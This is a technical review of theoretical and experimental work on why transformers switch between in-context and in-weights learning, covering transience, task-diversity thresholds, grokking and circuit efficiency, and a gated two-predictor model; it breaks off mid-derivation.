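# Theoretical models of the tradeoff between in-context and in-weights learning

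## The two strategies and the measurements to be explained

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, images or numbers turned into vectors) and predicts what comes next. Its attention layers let each position use information from earlier positions. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into a prediction, to reduce a loss ℓ, which measures prediction error. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a correct answer can come either from what training stored in them or from information in the input.

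In-context learning (ICL) means predicting from examples given in the input, with no change to the weights. In-weights learning (IWL) means predicting from associations stored in the weights during training. Interest in the contrast grew after 2020, when the language model GPT-3 was found to pick up tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed its training for this. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause in the training data. They built an artificial task that a small network can solve with either strategy and observed which one appeared. In later experiments of this type, many small transformers acquired ICL first and then lost it. Theoretical models of the tradeoff are meant to explain which strategy a network adopts, when it switches and why.

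### Telling the strategies apart

Suppose every training sequence lists letters, each followed by a number, and ends with a letter whose number the network must supply. Throughout training, K goes with 7, R with 4 and P with 2. One sequence runs K 7, R 4, P 2, K ?. The network can find the earlier K and copy the number after it, which is in-context learning (ICL). Or it can ignore the earlier pairs and answer 7 because K went with 7 in thousands of other sequences, which is in-weights learning (IWL). Both strategies give the right answer, so accuracy on the training sequences doesn't show which one the network is using.

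Two kinds of test sequence can distinguish in-context from in-weights learning. In W 0, Z 1, W ?, the letters W and Z never occurred in training, so the weights store nothing about them and only a network that uses the context will reliably answer 0. In R 4, P 2, K ?, the letter K occurred in training but has no match in the context, so only an association stored in the weights will produce 7.

Chan and colleagues ran these tests with images from Omniglot, a standard dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each sequence had eight image-label pairs followed by a query image. In the ICL test, the pairs showed two characters new to the network, four times each, and the labels 0 and 1 were reassigned to them in every sequence. The researchers compared the network's outputs for those two labels only, so chance accuracy was one half. In the IWL test, the characters kept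 their training labels, but the query's character did not appear in the eight pairs, and chance accuracy was about 1 in 1,600.

These tests do not fully separate the two strategies. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) added a harsher test that swaps the labels of familiar items. Given K 4, R 7, K ?, the answer 4 indicates ICL and 7 indicates IWL. In a side experiment on pre-processed images, networks trained on 1,600 characters never got above one half on this test, while networks trained on 12,800 did for a time. A network can therefore do well on the ordinary ICL test and still answer from its weights when the context contradicts them. In the same experiment, accuracy on the IWL test improved when the correct label appeared in the context beside the wrong item, so the networks were also using the context to narrow down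 an answer they partly remembered.

### Three kinds of task

Item-label classification is one of three task types in this literature. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes all three in the same way. Before training, the experimenter draws M tasks from a broad distribution. Every training sequence uses only those M tasks, and the experimenter tests whether the network generalizes by giving it new tasks from the same distribution. M is the task diversity, which Wurgaft and colleagues write as D.

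In classification, a task is an item with its label, and one sequence contains several tasks. In-context linear regression uses one task per sequence, a hidden vector $w$ of d numbers that maps each input vector to a numerical target. The network is given L input-target pairs and must predict the target of one more input. In the urn version, a task is an urn with fixed proportions of d colours, and the network predicts the colour of the next ball from L balls drawn with replacement. Markov chains are harder because each symbol's probabilities depend on the symbol before it, so the network has to track which symbols follow which.

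Each of these tasks has two ideal predictors, each optimal under a different prior, meaning the probabilities a learner gives to the possible tasks before seeing the context. The memorizing predictor assumes the task is one of the M training tasks, while the generalizing predictor assumes it comes from the full distribution. With urns, the memorizing predictor averages the M stored urns, giving more weight to those that better fit the balls drawn so far. The generalizing predictor counts the balls of each color. If $c$ of the L balls were red, and all possible urns were equally likely at the start, it gives red a probability of $(c+1)/(L+d)$.

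### The two predictors in linear regression

Regression has become the main testing ground because both predictors have short formulas. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) give these formulas in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, writing D and K for the d and L used here. In their setup, each task vector $w$ and each input $x_i$ come from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. The target is $y_i = w^\top x_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Under squared-error loss, the best prediction for a new input $x_{L+1}$ is $\hat w^\top x_{L+1}$, where $\hat w$ is the average of all possible task vectors, weighted by their probability given the context.

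If the prior puts probability 1/M on each training task $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, that average is a finite sum:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k\, w^{(k)}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(y_i - w^{(k)\top}x_i)^2\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(y_i - w^{(j)\top}x_i)^2\right)}$$

This is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. The weight $p_k$ shrinks exponentially with the squared error that stored task $k$ makes on the context examples.

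If the prior is instead the full normal distribution, the sum becomes an integral. The probability of $w$ given the context is then proportional to $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2\right)$, where $X$ is the L × d matrix of context inputs and $y$ the list of their targets. Completing the square gives the mean:

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I_d)^{-1}X^\top y$$

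with $I_d$ the d × d identity matrix. This is ridge regression, an ordinary least-squares fit with a mild pull towards zero. The M training tasks do not appear in it at all.

The two predictors can give very different estimates. In a one-dimensional example, the stored tasks are $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, the noise variance is $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, and the true task is a new one, $w = 0.5$. After a single example with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, dMMSE, the memorizing predictor, estimates 0.96 and ridge estimates 0.40. After ten such examples, ridge estimates 0.49, while dMMSE estimates 1.00 because the additional context increases the posterior weight it places on the wrong task, $w = 1$.

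The example also shows that the memorizing predictor depends on the context. It uses the examples to identify the stored task, and without them it can only return the average of all M. In classification, by contrast, a memorizing network can retrieve 7 from the query K alone. "In-weights" therefore has a narrower meaning in classification papers (answering without the context) than it has when applied to regression or urns (using the context to choose among stored tasks). Wurgaft and colleagues treat dMMSE and ridge in regression, in-weights and in-context learning in classification, and "retrieval" and "inference" in sequence modelling as instances of the same pair of strategies. The mapping is useful, but the measurements behind it differ. In classification, researchers can remove the matching example and measure how well the network still performs. In regression, they compare the network's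 outputs with the two formulas, or its error on training tasks with its error on new ones. Some papers also use "in-context learning" for both predictors, since both use the context. In that usage, the ability that disappears in regression is generalization to new tasks.

### Which data favour in-context learning

In most of their experiments, Chan and colleagues kept the network the same (12 layers, with 64 numbers representing each token) and changed the data. They first varied burstiness, the tendency of items to come in clusters. In a bursty sequence, the query's character appeared three times among the eight context pairs. A second character also appeared three times, so that copying the most frequent label would not work. The remaining sequences were drawn at random, and the query seldom had a match in the context. As the share of bursty sequences rose, accuracy increased on the ICL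 test and decreased on the IWL test.

Increasing the number of classes had a similar effect. With 90% of sequences bursty, going from 100 characters to 1,600 and then to 12,800 (by adding rotated and mirrored copies) strengthened ICL and weakened IWL. Rarer exposure to each character only partly explains this, because the 1,600-character network memorized more slowly even at an equal number of exposures per character. Giving a character several possible labels also helped ICL. So did more variety among the drawings of one character, which surprised the experimenters because variety makes the task harder. The variety evidently hampered memorization more than it hampered matching.

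Under all these conditions except skewed data, one strategy gained at the expense of the other. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the $r$-th most common character proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$, a Zipf distribution in which a larger $\alpha$ means more skew. At $\alpha = 1$, roughly the value for natural languages, a single network stored the ten most common characters in its weights and still learned new ones from context, though it never memorized the rare characters. Architecture also mattered, as recurrent networks of matched size, which process a sequence step by step without attention, stayed at chance on the ICL test.

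These effects have held up in later work. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) still treats rare tokens, burstiness and within-class variation as the conditions under which ICL emerges best. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) describes the same pattern in a one-layer transformer built as an electronic circuit, where 10 classes encourage memorization and 100 favour ICL. According to the paper, more classes, burstiness and noise have their effect because each makes memorization harder.

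### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training at $5 \times 10^5$ steps. By then, some of their networks had begun to drift from ICL to IWL, mostly when part of the data was not bursty. This drift makes sense because copying cannot answer a query that has no match in the context.

Singh and colleagues ruled out that explanation by making every training sequence bursty, so that the context always held the answer. They trained for up to $5 \times 10^7$ steps, a hundred times longer than the earlier study. The rest of the design stayed close to the original, with 1,600 characters, 20 drawings of each, eight pairs and a query per sequence, and a 12-layer model. Accuracy on the ICL test peaked after the point where the earlier study had stopped, then declined until the ability was gone. Meanwhile, accuracy on the IWL test rose slowly, and the training loss fell throughout.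 This loss of ICL, or of generalization to new tasks, as training continues is called transience.

Repetition of the same training sequences cannot be the cause, because the design allows about $10^{27}$ different sequences and even the longest run used fewer than two billion. The link between character and label does recur.

ICL was transient in nearly every variant in which it emerged. It faded at every network depth tested, and only weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights, seemed to prevent this. Training on more characters raised the peak of ICL and slowed its decline. More drawings per character also raised the peak, up to a point, but made the decline steeper. To compare the two directly, Singh and colleagues fixed the total at 256,000 image-label pairs and divided it into either 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each or 1,600 characters with 160 each. The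 version with more characters had the higher peak and the gentler decline. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed both the rise and the fall of ICL, and an exponent of 2 prevented it from emerging. They also replaced the images with word vectors from LLaMA language models in eight datasets, and ICL faded in all eight, on a shorter timescale. Each setting had only two random seeds, although the direction of the effect was the same in nearly all of them. Singh and colleagues did not train full-scale language models, so these results don't show that ICL fades in them.

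### A threshold in task diversity

Raventós and colleagues asked how many regression tasks a transformer must see before it can solve new ones. They used d = 8, up to L = 16 examples and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, trained an 8-layer transformer for 500,000 steps, and varied the number of training tasks M up to $2^{20}$ (about a million). With up to about $2^6$ tasks, the network performed like dMMSE, which is excellent on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. dMMSE also approaches ridge regression as the stored tasks fill the space, but the network did so much faster as M grew.

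They located the threshold by adding training data without adding tasks. Below a value between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, more sequences per task pushed the network towards memorizing, as one would expect at any M. Above it, more data brought the network closer to ridge, even though dMMSE would have achieved a lower training loss. A smaller network had its threshold near $2^{11.5}$. The threshold grew roughly in proportion to d, from about $2^{14}$ at d = 8 to $2^{16}$ at d = 32, although the volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with d.

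Imprecise storage of the tasks, at least in a simple form, does not account for the transformer's performance. Raventós and colleagues tested this by blurring each stored task in the dMMSE formula into a small normal distribution and choosing the amount of blur that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than the blurred formula.

Below the threshold, they also saw generalization appear and then fade. The distance between the small network's predictions and those of ridge regression fell to a minimum at some step $t^*$ and then grew again. For M up to $2^{10}$, $t^*$ increased roughly as $M^{0.47}$. Well above the threshold, the distance was still shrinking after two million steps.

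Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, mapped this rise and fall in the same regression problem, with d = 8, L = 15 and 500,000 training steps. Error on the training tasks came close to zero at every M. Error on new tasks followed four patterns:

| Task diversity M | Error on new tasks during training | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| $2^1$ to $2^3$ | Never improves | Matches dMMSE |
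| $2^4$ to $2^6$ | Improves somewhat, then worsens | Matches dMMSE |
| $2^7$ to $2^{11}$ | Reaches the level of ridge, then worsens | Between dMMSE and ridge |
| $2^{12}$ to $2^{20}$ | Reaches the level of ridge and stays there | Matches ridge |

For $2^4$ to $2^6$, the table follows the curves plotted in the paper's appendix, although the main text lists that range as free of forgetting. The effect persisted across changes in network size and learning rate and was stronger in higher dimensions.

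At step 500,000, networks trained on $2^7$ to $2^{11}$ tasks match neither predictor, which looks like a gradual transition in M. The training curves show that these networks had all matched ridge earlier and were moving towards dMMSE. The diversity threshold and transience may therefore be the same boundary, crossed either by changing M at a fixed number of steps t or by changing t at a fixed M. This would also help to explain why Panwar and colleagues saw agreement with ridge from $2^{12}$ tasks onwards, while Raventós and colleagues put the threshold above $2^{14}$. A network between those values can look like ridge at step 500,000 but move away from it with more data.

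Researchers disagree about whether the boundary ever stops moving. Raventós and colleagues interpret the threshold as a real change in the learning dynamics because four times more training did not shift it. Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced both the diversity effect and transience in urn, regression and classification tasks, but found that their urn networks kept moving slowly towards the memorizing predictor even at high M. Finite runs with a decaying learning rate cannot rule out a very late switch, so it is safer to define the threshold relative to training time, as the value of M above which a network trained for a given time generalizes.

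The decline also does not necessarily erase what the network had learned. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in a three-block transformer trained on regression. After the decline, removing the memorized information from the network's weights restored about half of the performance it had lost on new tasks since its peak.

### The puzzle

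Two things need explaining. The first is why a network learns a solution that is not the best one for its training data. In regression, dMMSE, the memorizing predictor, has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks, and nothing in the objective rewards success on any other task. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) calls generalization under these conditions "rather paradoxical". Limited capacity, meaning a limit on how much a network can store in its weights and retrieve, would explain why the network fails to memorize the training tasks. It would not explain why the network learns the solution that fits the distribution those tasks were drawn from, since, as Wurgaft and colleagues point out, there are many ways to fall short of the memorizing predictor.

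The other question is why a network gives up a solution that works. This is harder to explain in classification than in regression. Copying from the context can answer all of Singh and colleagues' training sequences, and their networks reached 100% accuracy on them, so no wrong answers were left to force a change. The loss can still fall, because it also penalizes correct answers given with less than full confidence. Singh and colleagues conjecture that attention always puts a little weight on items that do not match, which would make copying slightly less certain than recall, but they did not test this. In regression, the memorizing predictor has the lower loss, so a move towards it is no surprise. It is harder to explain why training leads to ridge regression first, and why the switch to the stored tasks comes later as M increases. At large M, nobody has trained long enough to see the switch.

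## Circuit efficiency and grokking in reverse

Grokking is a switch in the opposite direction from transience. A network first memorizes its training examples, answering them perfectly while failing on new ones, and generalizes only after much more training on the same data. Power and colleagues discovered the effect in small networks trained on arithmetic puzzles. The usual test case is modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible questions, and researchers test it on the rest. Singh and colleagues called the loss of ICL the opposite of grokking in a sense, so an explanation of grokking might also explain transience when run backwards.

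*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to two competing circuits, parts of the network that each carry out one identifiable computation. The memorizing circuit stores the answers to the training questions, while the generalizing circuit computes them, in this case by turning each number into a rotation and combining the rotations. Both get every training question right, so accuracy alone would not cause training to replace one with the other.

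Weight decay can explain why a network switches circuits. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the logits determine the answers' probabilities. Once the network gets every training example right, larger logits still lower the loss by making the correct answers more probable. But larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Shifting norm from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one therefore lowers the total loss. If the efficient circuit generalizes but is slow to learn, this shift happens late and produces grokking.

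### A model of two circuits

To check that these ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a model in which both circuits are fixed lookup tables and training only adjusts their strengths, written here as $a_{\text{gen}}$ and $a_{\text{mem}}$ (the paper uses $w$). On a training question, both tables give a logit of 1 to the correct answer and 0 to the others. On a test question, the memorizing table gives its 1 to a wrong answer, so the network answers correctly only when $a_{\text{gen}} > a_{\text{mem}}$. With 113 possible answers, the training loss is

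$$\ell = \ln\left(1 + 112\,e^{-(a_{\text{gen}}+a_{\text{mem}})}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(a_{\text{gen}}^{2/\kappa}P_{\text{gen}}^2 + a_{\text{mem}}^{2/\kappa}P_{\text{mem}}^2\right)$$

Here λ (α in the paper) is the strength of weight decay, and $P_{\text{gen}}$ and $P_{\text{mem}}$ are the norms each circuit needs to reach strength 1, so a smaller $P$ means a more efficient circuit. The exponent arises because multiplying every weight in a simple κ-layer network by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^\kappa$.

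The first term depends only on the sum of the strengths, so the penalty alone decides how to divide it. For κ < 2, the best division is the one at which adding a little strength costs the same in either circuit. The cost of adding strength to a circuit is proportional to $P^2 a^{2/\kappa - 1}$, and setting the two costs equal gives

$$\frac{a_{\text{gen}}}{a_{\text{mem}}} = \left(\frac{P_{\text{mem}}}{P_{\text{gen}}}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

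For κ ≥ 2, only the more efficient circuit remains. The simulation uses κ = 1.2, $P_{\text{gen}} = 1$ and $P_{\text{mem}} = 2$, so the generalizing circuit should end up eight times as strong as the memorizing one. This ratio does not depend on λ.

The model sets each circuit's learning speed separately, by writing its strength as a product of two numbers, $a = uv$, and letting gradient descent adjust both. The gradient for $u$ is proportional to $v$, so a circuit with a small starting $v$ grows slowly. Both circuits start with $u = 0$, but $v$ starts at 1 for the memorizing circuit and 0.005 for the generalizing one. Growth at the first step is proportional to $v^2$, so the memorizing circuit grows 40,000 times as fast.

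The simulation reproduced grokking. The generalizing circuit grew substantially only around step 2,500, and then replaced the memorizing circuit. When Varma and colleagues made the generalizing circuit less efficient, the test loss never fell. When they gave both circuits the same starting values, the test loss fell immediately. They present the model as showing that the ingredients are enough to produce grokking, and do not use it to predict when grokking occurs in real networks.

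### The critical dataset size

The efficiencies should depend on the number of training examples n, which Varma and colleagues write as D. A generalizing circuit already gives the correct output for any example added to the training set, so its norm need not change. A memorizing circuit has to store the new answer, so $P_{\text{mem}}$ rises. Memorization should therefore be more efficient when n is small and generalization more efficient when n is large, with the two equally efficient at a critical dataset size $n_{\text{crit}}$.

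Varma and colleagues measured the efficiencies in one-layer transformers. They trained some networks on questions with randomly assigned answers, so that these could only memorize, and others on large datasets, so that these almost purely generalized. For logits of a given size, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm as n grew, while the generalizing networks needed the same norm regardless of n. The values varied widely between random seeds.

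If efficiency decides the outcome, a network that has already generalized should go back to memorizing when its dataset shrinks below $n_{\text{crit}}$. Varma and colleagues predicted this reversal and named it ungrokking. To test the prediction, they trained networks on all 12,769 questions and continued training on a subset. With larger subsets the networks kept generalizing, but below a certain size test accuracy fell sharply to near zero, even though the smaller set contained nothing new. The subset size at which accuracy fell barely changed with the strength of weight decay, as the model implies, because λ cancels out. Ungrokking also appeared in nine other tasks, and in most of them the drop was again insensitive to weight decay.

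When a dataset is close to the critical size, the circuits should be about equally efficient. Of 200 networks trained from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 questions, at least six settled at intermediate test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. One of these reached about 0.7 with roughly 2,000 questions. Networks that started from the generalizing solution kept the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. The critical size therefore depends partly on where training starts, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that treating it as a single number is an oversimplification.

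### What the reversed order requires

Transient ICL needs a different measure of how much there is to memorize. In Singh and colleagues' data, only the pairing of character and label recurred, so the norm needed for in-weights learning should grow with the number of those pairs, M. A copying circuit should need about the same norm at any M. The usual candidate for this circuit is an induction head, which finds an earlier match to the current item and copies what followed it. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) supports this way of counting. It applies the efficiency argument to networks that combine stored facts, and reports that the speed of grokking depended on the ratio of inferred facts to basic facts, not on the amount of training data. That ratio determines how much more a memorizing circuit has to store.

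With M in place of n, the efficiency argument predicts four outcomes under weight decay:

| Learned faster | More efficient | Predicted course of training |
|---|---|---|
| In-weights | In-context | In-weights first, then in-context, as in grokking |
| In-context | In-weights | In-context first, then in-weights: transience |
| In-context | In-context | In-context learning appears and stays |
| In-weights | In-weights | In-context learning never takes over |

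For the argument to explain transience, ICL must be faster to learn and IWL must be more efficient, which means M must lie below some critical value. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reaches a similar condition on speed, in which the solution that eventually prevails is the slower one to learn. The argument also requires weight decay, or something that acts like it. Stronger decay should make ICL fade sooner, and removing decay should remove what drives the switch to IWL.

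### What weight decay did to in-context learning

Singh and colleagues' standard networks had no weight decay, and ICL faded in them anyway. The two-circuit model cannot produce this. With λ = 0, both circuits receive the same push $g$, so that $\dot u = gv$ and $\dot v = gu$ for small training steps. Solving these equations from $u = 0$ gives

$$a(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(0)^2 \sinh\left(2\int_0^t g\,ds\right)$$

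The integral is the same for both circuits, so the ratio of their strengths never changes. The circuit that starts stronger stays stronger, and the network neither groks nor loses what it has learned.

Singh and colleagues found that increasing weight decay made the decline in ICL shallower until it vanished over the training times they tested, whereas the explanation above implies that adding weight decay should create or hasten transience. In some of these runs, IWL rose and fell instead. They concluded that the in-context circuit is the lower-norm solution and that regularization may be a way to preserve ICL. To explain this result, Varma and colleagues suggest that weight decay favours induction heads for the same reason it favours generalization in grokking, given enough data.

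If ICL is both faster to learn and more efficient, it should persist under weight decay, and it did. But under the same assumption, efficiency can't explain why ICL fades. To explain grokking without weight decay, Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, as weight decay does. If ICL is the efficient solution, this bias would also help to preserve it, so the bias could not cause the fading either.

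A repaired account has to give up the assumption that both circuits fit the training data equally well. Suppose copying leaves a slightly higher prediction loss than recall, as Singh and colleagues conjecture. Let $\ell_{\text{ICL}}$ and $\ell_{\text{IWL}}$ be the prediction losses of the two solutions, without the penalty, and $N_{\text{ICL}}$ and $N_{\text{IWL}}$ their weight norms. ICL then has the lower total loss when

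$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(N_{\text{IWL}}^2 - N_{\text{ICL}}^2\right) > \ell_{\text{ICL}} - \ell_{\text{IWL}}$$

Without weight decay, the left side is zero and IWL dominates. With enough decay, ICL dominates, provided it has the smaller norm. This agrees with both findings, and with the training loss, which levelled off at a higher value under regularization instead of continuing to fall. It also predicts a switch at a particular λ, whereas the critical dataset size in grokking does not depend on λ. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains transience in regression by a similar tradeoff, using the local learning coefficient in place of weight norm.

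Too much decay brought transience back. Above a penalty coefficient of $10^{-4}$, ICL faded again, but IWL never developed either, so this was probably a network that could no longer afford any good solution. Grokking has a comparable upper limit. In a modular addition experiment in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all ten networks grokked at each decay strength from 0.1 to 1.0, but only three did at 2.0 and none at 5.0. (The two scales are not comparable, because Singh and colleagues added the penalty to the loss while experiments of this kind usually shrink the weights directly.)

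ICL still faded when Singh and colleagues applied weight decay only to the attention layers. It lasted better when they applied it only to the MLP layers, which process each position separately, or only to the ResNet, the image-processing network that feeds the transformer. Earlier work had located stored facts in MLP layers, so they took this as evidence that ICL normally fades because of competition from in-weights circuits.

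That reading is reasonable, but selective decay doesn't show which circuit has the smaller total norm. Penalizing the MLP layers discourages recall and penalizing attention discourages copying, whichever circuit has the smaller norm overall. In the small model of *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), weight decay on the attention head even makes ICL transient. The finding that decay on the whole network preserved ICL is stronger evidence, but it is still indirect. Singh and colleagues trained some networks on data that only ICL could solve and others on data that only IWL could solve, but they compared the networks' accuracy. Comparing their norms at equal logits, as Varma and colleagues did for modular addition, would test the efficiency claim directly.

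### Grokking and transience in one task

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) turned modular arithmetic into an in-context problem. Each sequence gives up to $L = 32$ examples of the rule $z = ax + by$ modulo 29, all with the same $a$ and $b$. The network is given $x$, $y$ and $z$ but must infer $a$ and $b$. Each pair $(a, b)$ is a task, and $M$ of the 841 possible tasks appear in training. He and colleagues also withheld some input pairs $(x, y)$ to test new inputs separately from new tasks.

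Six-layer networks ended training in one of four states, depending on M and the share of input pairs in the training data. Some succeeded only on tasks and inputs from training, while others generalized to new inputs, new tasks, or both. More input pairs helped the networks generalize to new inputs, as more data does in grokking, and more tasks helped them generalize to new tasks. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses the same problem to study grokking.

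Generalization to new tasks required about 256 ($2^8$) training tasks. With 256 tasks, a six-layer network's accuracy on new tasks rose and then fell, and the network had largely lost the ability by the end of training. Four-layer networks showed the same decline in some conditions, but it disappeared with more tasks or more input pairs. Two-layer networks never learned to solve new tasks with 256 training tasks. He and colleagues attribute the decline to a memorizing circuit that is suppressed at first but eventually dominates, helped by the deeper network's spare capacity.

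All this happened with strong weight decay (2.0), so weight decay does not always preserve generalization. The result is consistent with the efficiency argument if 256 tasks lie below the critical M. Memorizing 256 number pairs may well be more efficient than implementing the general method. To solve a new task, the network must express the new input as a combination of earlier ones, $(x, y) = \sum_i c_i (x_i, y_i)$, and combine their answers with the same coefficients, $z = \sum_i c_i z_i$, all modulo 29. He and colleagues found signs of this computation in four-layer networks, while two-layer networks mostly relied on a simpler method that needs an earlier input proportional to the new one.

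However, the experiment cannot establish that efficiency caused the switch. He et al. did not measure the norms, and networks that solved new tasks did worse on the training tasks, so memorizing also lowered the prediction loss. Varying weight decay in the six-layer network at M = 256 would help separate the two explanations. If norm drives the switch, stronger decay should make it happen earlier. The published search over decay strengths covered only two-layer networks, which did not generalize at M = 256 and so could not show the switch.

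### Disputes over weight norm

Several later papers question whether weight norm explains even grokking. Varma and colleagues had already named grokking without weight decay as the biggest limitation of their account. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites a case from 2023 in which the norm rose while a network learned to generalize. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, induced grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights, and found that adding depth could make a network grok or ungrok with no explicit penalty. The sparse case is a modest challenge, since Varma and colleagues' theorem also covers penalties on the absolute size of weights, with efficiency defined by whichever penalty is used. The effect of depth is harder to reconcile with their account.

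Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, go further and say that their experiments refute the link to weight decay. They trained a network on the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already grokked addition with a different modulus. The new network generalized from 20% of the data, below the usual critical size of about 25%, without weight decay and while its weight norm rose. But the teacher's probabilities carry information that the bare answers lack, so the usual critical size need not apply. Without a teacher, their network grokked within 15,000 steps on 30% of the data only with weight decay.

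Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* by rescaling a small network's weights after every training step to hold the norm constant. The network grokked at every norm they tried near the usual value, but each increase of 10% of that value roughly doubled the time it took. This counts against the idea that a network must shrink to a particular norm before it can generalize. It is compatible with circuit efficiency, because even with a fixed total norm, moving weight to the more efficient circuit gives larger logits. The relation changed when the network included layer normalization, which rescales internal signals and so weakens the link between weight size and output. Most transformers use layer normalization, so total norm is a doubtful measure of efficiency in the networks where ICL fades.

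Efficiency also explains little about timing. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) finds that the time to generalize falls roughly as $\lambda^{-0.64}$, which comparing final losses does not predict. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between memorization and generalization, but its predictions of the model size at which grokking begins agreed poorly with experiment when weight decay varied.

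The closest parallel to transient ICL may be a collapse that comes after grokking. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a three-layer network on images of handwritten digits for about $10^7$ steps, without weight decay. Test accuracy rose late, as in grokking, and then fell to about 50% while training accuracy stayed perfect. A transformer trained on modular addition also lost its ability to generalize. Unlike ungrokking, which requires a smaller dataset, this collapse happened with the data unchanged. Weight decay reduced the loss of accuracy in the image network, just as it slowed the loss of ICL in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

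## Choosing by expected error: the gated two-predictor model

To explain why ICL fades without weight decay, the circuit-efficiency account had to assume that copying has a slightly higher prediction loss than recall. *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases its explanation entirely on such differences in error and leaves out weight norm. (Its first author is Bryan Chan, not the Stephanie Chan who led the 2022 study of data properties.) In its model, a network contains an in-context predictor and an in-weights predictor, and for each input it uses the one with the lower expected error. ICL fades once the in-weights predictor has been trained on enough examples for its expected error to fall below that of the in-context predictor.

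### Two predictors and a gate

The task is classification with C possible labels. Each input $\tilde x$ consists of L item-label pairs and a query item $x$. Labels may be noisy because each item has a fixed probability distribution $y^*(x)$ over the labels, and a new label is sampled from it each time the item appears.

The in-weights predictor $g$ is a lookup table with one entry per item. It ignores the context and returns its current estimate of $y^*(x)$. The in-context predictor $h$ stores nothing about which label goes with which item. It averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to items that resemble the query:

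$$h(\tilde x) = \epsilon\mathbf{1} + (1-C\epsilon)\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_l - x\rVert_A)}{\sum_{j=1}^{L}\exp(-\lVert x_j - x\rVert_A)}\, y_l$$

Each context label $y_l$ is a list of C numbers, with a 1 in that label's position and 0 elsewhere, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The small number ε gives every label some probability, which keeps the loss finite. The distance between items depends on a learned matrix $A$ whose size cannot exceed a constant B, so B limits how sharply $h$ can concentrate on a matching item. When $h$ concentrates sharply enough, it copies that item's label, as an induction head does.

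A gate $\alpha(\tilde x)$ between 0 and 1 mixes the two predictors (this α is unrelated to the Zipf exponent):

$$f(\tilde x) = \alpha(\tilde x)\,g(x) + (1-\alpha(\tilde x))\,h(\tilde x)$$

The analysis starts with an ideal gate, which equals 1 if $g$'s expected loss on new data is no higher than $h$'s, and 0 otherwise. The gate's value can differ between inputs, so one network can answer common items from its weights and rare ones from the context, as the 2022 study observed under skewed data. Gates between circuits also appear in models of Markov-chain tasks.

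### How the two errors change with training

The loss here is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. When labels are noisy, even a perfect table has a loss equal to the entropy of $y^*(x)$, a measure of how unpredictable the label is. A table that is still learning has some excess loss on top. Suppose training has presented $x$ as the query $n_x$ times ($N_x$ in the paper), and label $i$ was correct $n_i$ times. A standard estimator, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov, adds one half to each count:

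$$g(x)_i = \frac{n_i + \tfrac12}{n_x + \tfrac{C}{2}}$$

Chan, Chen and colleagues put its excess loss at roughly

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log n_x}{n_x}$$

with a natural logarithm. The excess shrinks towards zero as sightings of $x$ accumulate, and more slowly when there are more labels. Sightings of other items don't help, so the entries for rare items stay inaccurate longest.

For $h$, the important quantity is $k$, the number of context labels that differ from the correct one. If the items are vectors of length at most 1 and the labels are deterministic, the loss satisfies

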